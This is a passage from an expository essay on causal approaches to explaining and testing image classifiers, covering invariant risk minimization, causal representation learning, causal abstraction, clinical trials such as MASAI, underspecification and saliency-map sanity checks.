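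The photographs don't determine the answers at the higher levels. In a second collection, a careless annotator could have looked only at the scenery and written "cow" for 95% of the pastures and "camel" for 95% of the deserts. Backgrounds and labels would occur together exactly as often as before, so someone with only the table of backgrounds and labels couldn't tell which collection it came from. But leading the animals onto sand would now change most of the "cow" labels to "camel", and P(cow | do(sand)) would be 0.05 instead of 0.5.

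This limit concerns the world behind the photographs, not the network, on which anyone can intervene directly.

The common practice of shuffling data also discards evidence that could help. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset came from different groups of writers, and that its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would be alike. Shuffling hides which patterns held for every group and which held only for some.

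### Predicting a cause from its effect

Schölkopf uses the term "anticausal learning" for cases where a classifier has to infer a cause from its effect, such as a tumor from its shadow on an X-ray.

The direction matters because a rule from cause to effect tends to stay the same when circumstances change, while the reverse rule often doesn't. Suppose 80% of patients with a tumor have a certain shadow, and so do 10% of patients without one. A patient with the shadow has a 47% chance of having a tumor in a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have tumors, but only a 7% chance in a screening program where 1% do. X-rays work the same way in both places, but a classifier with the right probabilities for the clinic would greatly overestimate the chance of a tumor in the screening program.

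Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which ordinary training prefers the effect even when the cause is available. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ², X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

If σ² is 10, the best prediction of Y from both variables gives the cause, X₁, a weight of 1/11 and the effect, X₂, a weight of 10/11. If σ² is 20, the weights are 1/21 and 20/21. A prediction from X₁ alone is less accurate, but its weight is 1 in both cases, and that weight stays correct even if someone sets X₂ to a million.

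### Invariant risk minimization

That example suggests a way to find causes without a causal diagram: collect data under several conditions and keep only the relationships that hold in all of them. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, builds this into training. A representation Φ turns the image into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a score. With Rₑ for the average loss on training set e, the objective is

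minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, such that w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every set e

Ordinary training has the same sum but no condition. The condition forces Φ to drop any feature whose best use differs between sets.

In the cow and camel example, suppose a second set of photographs has backgrounds that agree with the label only half the time, while shape still agrees 90% of the time. If Φ keeps both cues, the best weights are 2.20 for shape and 2.94 for background in the first set, but 2.20 and 0 in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. If Φ keeps only the background, the best weight also differs, from 2.94 in the first set to 0 in the second. If Φ keeps only shape, the best weight is 2.20 in both sets. A representation that keeps neither cue also satisfies the condition, but its loss is much higher, so IRM keeps only shape.

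The classifier now gives the cow on the beach a 90% probability of "cow" instead of 32%. But its accuracy on the first set falls from 95% to 90%, because it no longer uses a cue that helped there.

The condition is hard to enforce directly, since checking it means training a separate classifier for every set. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (∂Rₑ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

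Here Φ produces the score and w is a single number that multiplies it. If scaling all the scores slightly up or down would lower the loss on some set, the classifier isn't the best one for that set, and the derivative of the loss with respect to w is not zero. The classifier trained on the first set is far too confident on the second, where its derivative is 0.46 and its penalty is 0.21. A classifier that uses only shape has a derivative of zero on both sets.

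On the colored test digits described earlier, IRM scored 66.9%, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training. The highest expected accuracy for a classifier that ignores color is 75%.

### Why invariance has disappointed

In the toy example, much of the benefit comes from the second set of photographs rather than from the new objective. When the two sets are combined in equal numbers, the background agrees with the label 72.5% of the time, and ordinary training gives it a weight of 0.97, well below the 2.20 for shape.

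| Training | Accuracy, first set | Accuracy, second set | "Cow" for the cow on the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, first set only | 95% | 50% | 32% |
| Ordinary, both sets together | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| IRM, both sets | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An ordinary classifier trained on the combined photographs makes the same decisions as the IRM classifier and differs only in its confidence. The decisions would match as long as more than a ninth of the photographs came from the second set. The penalty also needs careful tuning. It is only 0.0006 for the ordinary classifier, so its weight λ has to exceed about 140 before a classifier that uses shape alone scores better on the objective.

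Experiments on images support the same conclusion. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who introduced IRM, later built DomainBed, a suite for testing whether image classifiers still work on kinds of pictures absent from training. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) cites their work as evidence that ordinary training was still the state of the art on many such problems. This is a difficulty for the causal view because the specialized methods had extra information about which training set each picture came from.

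The theory also has gaps. Arjovsky and colleagues' proof that IRM's rule carries over to new conditions covers only linear models, and it needs a number of training sets that grows with the number of parameters in the representation. They often found two sets sufficient in practice, but couldn't extend the proof to nonlinear networks. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that earlier nonlinear results guaranteed that a rule is invariant across the training sets, but not that it works elsewhere. According to *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023), there was still no proof that solving IRM's original problem minimizes the worst loss over all conditions.

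Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in 2020 that IRM can fail. Even a linear model trained with it may keep using unstable features unless there are more training sets than such features. For nonlinear models, they constructed a classifier that almost satisfies IRM's condition on the training sets but behaves like an ordinarily trained one on most images from new conditions. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives a simple case in which several rules are invariant and IRM picks the one with the lowest training loss, which does worse than another under new conditions.

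Large networks can often bring the loss on every training image close to zero, partly by memorizing the exceptions. The derivative in the penalty is then close to zero too, whatever cues the network uses. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* warns that penalties based on training error may therefore accept solutions that rely on spurious features.

Anticausal learning is a problem for IRM itself. If 80% of the animals in the second set were cows, the odds that a cow-like outline belonged to a cow would be 36 to 1 there, compared with 9 to 1 in the first set. No single rule would then be best for both sets, even one based on shape. The problem disappears only if the cue completely determines the label, as a clear view of the whole animal usually does.

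Defenders can reply that these failures count against one method, not against Pearl's argument. IRM needs training sets that differ in the right way, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, creates such differences by varying the strength of each spurious cue. If every training set has the same bias, neither IRM nor ordinary training can detect it. Before DomainBed existed, Arjovsky and colleagues also offered an explanation for why ordinary training succeeds. When annotators label pictures from what they see, and nearly always agree, the rule from pixels to labels is stable, and a network that fits enough varied pictures will approach it. They expected this to take data from a great many environments. The builders of current foundation models have in effect taken this approach by training on very varied pictures.

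### Recovering the hidden factors

Pearl's methods start from a list of variables, which an image doesn't provide. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that causation presumably happens between the things in front of the camera rather than between pixels. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover those things, such as the animal, the ground and the light, and the causal relations among them.

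Images alone are not enough for this. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can separate independent hidden factors without assumptions about both the model and the data. A simple case shows why. Let z₁ stand for the animal's shape and z₂ for the background, and let both follow independent bell curves with variance 1. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Like z₁ and z₂, u₁ and u₂ follow independent bell curves with variance 1, and they contain the same information. Any process that draws pictures from z₁ and z₂ can be rewritten to draw the same pictures from u₁ and u₂. A million photographs would fit both descriptions equally well, but changing u₁ alters the animal and the background together.

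Interventions can show which description is right. If a second set of photographs has more varied backgrounds, so that z₂ has variance 4, only z₂ changes in the first description, while in the second u₁ and u₂ both change and become correlated. A method that looks for the description in which each intervention changes as little as possible will pick the right one.

These guarantees depend on demanding conditions. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) lists six behind the strongest results for general nonlinear images. Each intervention must affect exactly one factor and cut that factor off from its usual causes. The interventions must come in pairs, and the two in each pair must differ enough. The images within each set must be independent of one another, and the researcher must know how many factors there are. Photographs taken first in pastures and then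 in deserts meet hardly any of these conditions.

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three methods on a real system that was meant to be easy. A camera looked down a tunnel at a light source through two rotating polarizing filters. Five known settings controlled the system: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. None of the methods consistently recovered these settings.

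One of the three methods scored 0.89 on images from a noise-free simulation of the tunnel, where 1 means perfect correlation with the true settings, but only 0.29 on the real photographs. It also had to infer which settings influenced which, and its causal diagrams for the real data averaged 7.6 errors among ten possible connections. Camera noise is the likely cause, since the method assumes that the same settings always produce the same image. Another method recovered the colors but not the filter angles, and the third failed on both real and simulated images. A network trained with labels recovered all five settings, so the photographs contained the necessary information.

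Gamella and colleagues stress that only failure is conclusive on a test this simple, because a method that passes could still fail on harder scenes. They also found the methods very sensitive to implementation choices, so some of the failures may come from the training rather than the theory. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) later used the tunnel's images for a different purpose, running them through CLIP and testing simple predictors built on the resulting features.

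Some researchers have responded by aiming for less than exact recovery of the hidden variables. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) argues that exact recovery is rarely the right goal, because swapping or rescaling these variables can leave everything of interest unchanged. Acartürk and colleagues proved that under weaker conditions a method can still recover a group of factors as a block, without separating them.

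They then tested the strict and weaker versions on simulated pictures of a robot arm. When the pictures met all six conditions, the strict version estimated the arm's six joint angles with typical errors of 7 to 27 degrees. It used no labels during training, but the researchers needed the true angles of 1,000 further examples to convert its output into angles. Its accuracy was comparable to that of a supervised method trained on about 6,500 labeled poses. When trained with labels for the whole dataset, the supervised method had errors of 2 to 6 degrees.

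In videos that broke all six conditions, the designated block explained 61% of the variation in the joint angles, compared with 23% for the same network trained without the causal objective. That is real progress, but only the joint angles varied. Keeping the camera, lighting and background fixed removes most of what makes photographs of cows difficult.

Progress on natural photographs is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the true factors behind them. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives this reason for using *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of 200,000 simulated images and 3 million video frames whose makers know every hidden variable.

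### How much a concept changes the output

Causal tools are more immediately useful for studying a finished network, because researchers can intervene on it as often as they like. The causal effect of a concept C on an output f is the difference between setting the concept to present and setting it to absent:

effect = E[ f | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f | do(C = 0) ]

Comparing photographs with and without the concept gives a different number from changing the concept alone. In the first cow and camel set, the original classifier's average probability of "cow" is 90% for cow-like outlines and 10% for camel-like ones, a gap of 80 percentage points. But switching only the outline, as calculated earlier, changes the output by 32 points. The rest of the gap arises because most cow-like outlines appear on grass. For the background, the comparison gives a gap of 90 points, while switching only the background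 changes the output by 67. Someone who relied on comparisons would conclude that the classifier uses shape almost as much as background.

*CHIME*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Biswas, 2020), describes a way to estimate such effects when nobody can edit the concept directly. People look at heatmaps and name what the highlighted regions show. An algorithm then infers a causal diagram of the named concepts and the model's outputs. From this diagram, the method estimates how the outputs would change if a concept were present or absent. In tests on two vision models, Biswas found evidence that the estimates reflected the concepts that caused the predictions.

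The method lets users ask what-if questions in ordinary words, but each step can introduce errors. A heatmap may highlight the wrong region, people may name the wrong property of a correctly highlighted region, and algorithms that infer causes from observations depend on strong assumptions. Editing the photograph removes the need for a causal diagram, but the edit must change only the concept.

### Testing an account of the network's insides

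Causal abstraction applies the same idea to the network's internal parts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability that would guard against "just-so" stories, plausible accounts with no connection to what the model does. In the basic test, described earlier for a network that adds three numbers, researchers copy activations from one run into another.

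The formal version has to say which activations stand for which variable in the account. In the strict definition, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) restates, each variable gets its own group of low-level parts, with a rule for reading its value from them. Some parts may belong to no variable. Since meanings are often spread over many neurons, researchers usually apply a reversible map φ to the activations first and look for the groups in its output. If h is the layer's activations in the run they want to change and h′ those in the run they copy from, the new activations are

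φ⁻¹( φ(h) with the variable's group replaced by the same group from φ(h′) )

The account passes if it correctly predicts the network's output after every such swap. In practice, researchers train φ by gradient descent to make the outputs match the predictions, then report how often they match on new pairs of inputs.

Whether an account passes depends almost entirely on which maps are allowed for φ. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible map, every account that gives the right outputs passes for every network that solves the task. This happens because each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can in effect identify the input from its pattern and arrange for every swap to give the required output. The proof assumes that different inputs never produce identical activations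 in a layer, that each layer can still lead to every possible output, and that the network has room for the account's steps in the right order. It also assumes a countable set of possible inputs, which digital images satisfy because their pixels have finitely many values.

This happens in practice too. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model must fill in the right name at the end. With a complicated map, a simple account of this task matched 100% of the time on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. A linear map came close to a perfect match only on a fully trained model. The complicated map also did badly on sentences with names it hadn't been trained on. Testing on new kinds of input and on untrained networks can therefore expose some meaningless matches.

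An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no one had yet found a nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even linear maps can pass the test for the wrong reason.

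A made-up image network with two activations shows how. The first, d, is +1 for photographs taken by day and −1 for those taken at night, and no later layer uses it. The second, s, determines the answer, which is "cow" if s is positive and "camel" if it is negative. Take two photographs of camels, one by day and one at night, both with s = −0.5. If φ rotates the activations by 45 degrees, one of the new coordinates is (d + s)/√2. Copying that coordinate from the day photograph into the night run changes s to +0.5, so the answer becomes "cow". Copying it from the night photograph into the day run leaves the answer at "camel". On this pair, the network therefore passes a test of the false account that daylight causes the answer "cow".

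Sutter and colleagues produced the same effect in real language models, with maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In one model, they could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. A less obviously false result came from two-digit addition in Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, where their map seemed to find the variable that records whether to carry a one. When they removed the two dimensions the map used, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The model can apparently add without those dimensions, although later layers may have compensated for the loss.

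## The view that testing can stand in for explanation

A false explanation of a network can pass even a causal test of the network's insides, so some people would rather judge networks by their results. Medicine has long judged drugs this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it works, and they have used lithium as a mood stabilizer for half a century without a settled explanation of its effect. On this view, a network that reads medical images should have to pass the same kind of trial as a drug, and nobody has to understand it first.

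### The case from medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument in 2019. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the causes involved. Doctors often don't know the causes, and plausible theories have misled them. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that this theory was false.

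If a network misses fewer tumors than a readable model, choosing the readable one puts patients at risk for an uncertain benefit. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". London instead proposes restricting each network to tasks on which researchers have tested it, comparing it with current practice in trials that follow patients forward in time, and continuing to audit it in use. In London's view, the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk correctly described patients who receive the usual care, but nobody had tested it for deciding who needs that care.

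Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that the word "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people who ask for it usually want something else, such as a justified decision or protection from discrimination. There may be more direct ways to get those. A bank worried about discrimination, for example, can compare its network's decisions for men and women with similar finances. Krishnan also distinguishes causes from justifications. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary with the same title, compares giving a causal account of a network to a person describing how their neurons are firing when asked for reasons. Krishnan concedes that the paper makes no decisive case for abandoning the concept.

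Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a narrower argument in 2021, calling it a "false hope" that current explanation methods could help doctors judge a network's decision about an individual patient. A heatmap shows only where the evidence was, so doctors have to guess the rest, and people tend to guess whatever makes medical sense. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing instead, including on data from other hospitals, but they accept explanations as a tool for developers looking for faults.

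Rudin also distrusts post hoc explanations but concludes that hospitals should use readable models. London's charge of prejudice applies to that proposal only when the readable model is less accurate. Krishnan's objection is broader, because a readable model may also fail to give people the justification or fairness they wanted.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls London's position "reliabilism". Grote considers opacity a problem when it gets in the way of two aims: ensuring that a model works beyond its original data, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. A trial can measure progress on both.

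### The MASAI trial

The best evidence for the testing view comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. In European programs, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a network gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

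When the researchers checked safety partway through, their analysis of the first 80,033 women indicated that AI support was not reducing the number of cancers found, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning.

The final analysis is *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Interval cancers are often aggressive, and they include cancers that screening missed.

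| Outcome | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers without more false alarms and had 44% less screen-reading to do.

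The effect on interval cancers is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the 12% difference runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents it as a reduction due to AI. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%.

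Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because participants were assigned at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, favors the first possibility because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says studies of later screening rounds will help show the long-term benefits and risks.

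MASAI is strong evidence that a network can improve care without anyone explaining its scores. But the trial tested a procedure in which at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram. Although the network's marks did not explain its scores, they gave radiologists something to check. The trial was also limited to one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system, and moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

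*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes another randomized trial, ScreenTrustMRI, which was open to women whose mammograms radiologists had read as negative but a network had scored in the top 6.9%. The researchers randomly assigned these women to have an MRI scan or not. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among women who had the scan. This shows that MRI helped women with high scores, but because both groups had high scores, it doesn't show that the network chose better than another method would have.

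### Same test score, different behavior

A trial provides evidence about the particular network it used, and another network with the same test score may behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained groups of networks on the same data with the same procedure. The networks in each group differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They had similar scores on the usual held-out test but performed differently on stress tests, which use images that differ from the training data in a chosen way. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification because the training data and the usual test don't determine which of many equally good networks training will produce.

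The cow and camel classifier shows how a seed can have this effect. Suppose that shape and background both match the label in every training photograph. Gradient descent then changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. If the shape weight starts at 0.1 and the background weight at −0.1, the difference stays at 0.2, and the classifier gives the cow on the beach a 55% probability of "cow". With the starting values swapped, it gives 45% and labels the photograph "camel". Both classifiers score 100% on new photographs of the same kind. If someone reverses all the backgrounds, the first still scores 100%, but the second scores 0%.

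D'Amour and colleagues found less extreme versions of this in real image networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies' accuracy was almost identical on the standard test set but varied much more on some kinds of altered image, such as pixelated ones. Copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs differed most on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Copies of a skin disease classifier differed more in their accuracy on particular skin types than in their overall accuracy. A hospital that looked only at the usual test score could not have identified the copies that did worse in these cases.

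Software updates raise a similar problem. MASAI tested version 1.7 of the AI system Transpara, but not the newer version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the two. Version 2.1 looks like an improvement because it gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, though the share of interval cancers given that score was about the same (44.5%, compared with 45.0% for version 1.7).

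### More combinations than any test can hold

Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu raise a different objection in *Deep Nets* (2018). Scenes combine objects, positions, viewpoints and lighting, and the number of combinations grows so fast that no finite test set can cover them. With 1,000 kinds of object, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five for a scene. If each object can appear from ten angles, there are 100,000 times as many. Yuille and Liu expect deep networks to be part of the solution but think vision will also need other approaches.

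Testers can estimate a network's average error rate, however many combinations exist, by testing it on images drawn at random from those it will receive in use. A network that makes no mistakes on 3,000 such images has an error rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But the remaining errors could all come from one rare and dangerous situation in which the network always fails, such as a child half hidden behind a parked car. The estimate also stops being valid when the mix of images changes.

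Recent results show how uneven performance can be even on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them about images. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers ran each model six times on every question and calculated how often it would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

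The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On average, they got all 16 answers right for only 85.8% of the groups, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. They got at least one answer right in every group.

Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times, so the pattern of errors is more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2% of single tries. If those errors had been spread at random, it would have got all 16 answers right for 70% of the groups. It did better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Testers can easily find such a fault if they happen to ask the right question, but may miss it with a similar one. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of 18 models failed on the same variant. On the other three variants, the 18 models together gave 11 wrong answers in 324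 tries. This supports Yuille and Liu, since success on three variants of a task was poor evidence about the fourth.

A language model sorted the wrong answers and attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). Extra reasoning helped much less in vision tasks than in mathematical and algorithmic ones. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of groups with 16 correct answers rose from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision tasks and from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematical and algorithmic tasks.

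The exam probably overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. Individual raters also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues didn't test whether people were consistent across variants and repeated tries.

### Wider tests and monitoring after release

Defenders of testing can reply that tests revealed all these faults. Nobody had to read a network's weights to discover that copies of a network diverge on images from a new camera or that models miscount mugs. The remedy would be to test more widely before release and keep measuring afterwards, as London proposes. Lång also calls for continuous monitoring of AI in screening programs.

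Wider tests work well against underspecification when people know which conditions will vary. A hospital can try a network on its own cameras and on patients of every skin type, and reject a copy that fails. It can't test for a condition that nobody has thought of. The photographer's tag on the horse pictures was such a condition, and researchers thought of the test that exposed it only after seeing a heatmap. Explanations can therefore improve testing even if doctors shouldn't rely on them for individual patients.

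Monitoring can catch problems that nobody foresaw, but only if someone eventually learns the right answers. In breast screening, that can take two years. At the rate in MASAI's AI group, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would expect only about 16 interval cancers among them. Chance could easily produce anything from 8 to 24, so the clinic would probably not notice a fault that increased the number by a third. Larger programs can detect smaller changes. In November 2026, England launched a trial set to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, more than six times as many as in MASAI, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

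The comparison with drugs works best for a network that does one narrow task on standardized images, as in mammography. Even there it is imperfect, because a drug keeps the same formula for decades, while a software update can replace the network overnight. The comparison is much weaker for a general model that answers any question about any photograph, because nobody can list the model's uses in advance, so no trial can include a representative sample of them.

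## Do explanations of single decisions match what the network used?

Heatmaps are difficult to check because nobody knows which parts of a photograph the network used. If the heatmap for "cow" covers the grass, either the network relied on the grass or the heatmap is wrong, and looking at the heatmap doesn't reveal which is true. A heatmap that covers the cow is just as hard to check, but people are less likely to question it.

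Researchers therefore test explanation methods indirectly. They can damage the network and see whether the heatmap changes, delete the pixels it highlights and see whether the task becomes harder, or plant a cue in the training images so that they know what the network learned to use.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested the minimal requirement that a heatmap explaining a network should change when the network changes. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers, starting at the final layer and working back until no learned weights remained. After each step they made a new heatmap for the same photograph and compared it with the heatmap from the trained network. They repeated this with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and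 pictures of clothing.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Guided Backprop failed. This variant of the gradient method replaces negative values with zero on the way back through each ReLU, and its map of a bird stayed almost the same when the whole network was random. The map from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's map by Grad-CAM's, also stayed almost the same. Both maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without a trained network.

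In the integrated gradients map, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the pixels' shares no longer matched the original ones, so pixels that had counted for the class could now count against it. The outline remains visible partly because the method uses a black baseline, which gives black pixels no share whatever the weights are. The map of a handwritten digit on a black background therefore shows the digit even for a random network.

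In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop's map for a handwritten 0 still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, which an analyst could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the result may have depended on the choice of images. When a picture contains only a digit, a map has nothing else to highlight, and even a random network responds to the digit's edges. Correct maps for the random and the trained network could therefore look alike. So they built images in which only part of the content mattered to the task. Each image combined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and they trained a ResNet-18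 network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. For the trained network, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop both highlighted only the espresso. For a random network, both methods highlighted both pictures, so Guided Backprop passed this version of the check.

This is good evidence that Guided Backprop's maps depend on the network in some cases. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps from examples, without scoring them over many images. Their result also doesn't help with an ordinary photograph of one bird, where the method's map for a trained network is still hard to distinguish from its map for a random one. They conclude more broadly that the test is too weak to choose between methods that pass it.

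*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that a method that outputs noise can easily pass the test, because its heatmaps before and after randomization won't match. It also argues that the test can be too strict. Randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and filters with large activations are likely to still influence the output strongly, so a correct heatmap should change only partly. The test can therefore expose a method that ignores the network, but passing it doesn't show that a heatmap is right. Researchers still sometimes treat a pass as evidence that it is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, found little similarity between its maps before and after randomization and took this as a sign that they show what the model sees.

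### Deleting pixels and training again

A map can depend on the network and still mark the wrong pixels. One check is to delete the marked pixels and see whether the score falls, though Petsiuk and colleagues warned that the holes themselves may affect the score.

Hooker and colleagues dealt with this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) by training a new network on the damaged images, a procedure they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They ranked each image's pixels by their importance in the heatmap, replaced a top share of them, such as 10%, with a constant value, trained a network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. They repeated this with larger shares. If accuracy fell steeply, the marked pixels contained information needed for the task. They trained five networks for every method and share to allow for chance, and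 found that many popular methods did no better than marking pixels at random.

Later experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), deleting the pixels chosen by integrated gradients, Guided Backprop or DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP) did not reduce the accuracy of new networks until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and three other methods did much better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found Grad-CAM among the best methods and integrated gradients among the poor ones, and remarks that satisfying axioms evidently doesn't ensure that a method finds the important pixels. That comparison required training 120 networks, to cover eight methods, five shares of pixels and three repeats. Doing the same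 on ImageNet would have taken too much computation.

ROAR tests whether the task needs the marked pixels, but the original network may have used pixels that the task doesn't need. Suppose every photograph of a cow has grass at the bottom and a hedge at the top, and the network uses only the grass, so a faithful heatmap marks the grass. Once the grass is removed, a new network can learn to use the hedge and be just as accurate, which gives the faithful heatmap a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant cue is gone.

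The test also favors blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). Blurring a heatmap can't add information about the network, so it shouldn't improve the score. It probably does because a network can often infer a deleted pixel from its neighbors, but not when a solid patch is missing. In the CIFAR-10 experiments from 2021, for example, smoothing the maps of one method, InputIBA, raised its score to about the level of Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM's low-resolution maps are smooth too, so part of its lead may come from smoothness rather than faithfulness.

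### Planting a cue

When researchers plant a cue, they know the right answer in advance. Both methods passed a small test of this kind on the espresso and baboon images, although Yona and Greenfeld knew where to look.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal that a network relies on an artifact to someone who doesn't know what the artifact is. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they added artifacts to training images and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them. They then tested heatmaps, scores for the importance of concepts, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. None of these methods worked reliably, and they did worst on artifacts that people barely notice, such as a slight blur in the background. Heatmaps also marked artifacts in networks that didn't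 use them.

The source tag on the horse pictures was easier to identify from a heatmap than a blur is. The tag was readable text in one corner, so users could spot it when a heatmap marked that corner. A blur covers a large area that also contains everything else in the background, so a heatmap can mark the area correctly and still leave the user thinking the network used the trees. Heatmaps also mark cues the network ignores, so even a bright spot over a visible tag is only a reason to suspect the tag until someone removes it and runs the network again.

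### An impossibility theorem

The tests so far compare methods on particular networks, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit for a whole family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. These methods satisfy completeness, the axiom that fixes the sum of the shares. They are also linear, meaning that if the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the share it would get if its function were the whole output.

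The theorem concerns how the output would respond if one feature changed by a limited amount, which is what people usually want to learn from a share. A user might ask whether the pixels of a watermark affect a diagnosis, or whether a higher income would help a loan application.

For a network that depends on a single feature, completeness and linearity require the feature's share to equal the output at its actual value minus the output at the baseline. For example, if the baseline is 0 and the actual value is 0.8, the share is the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0.

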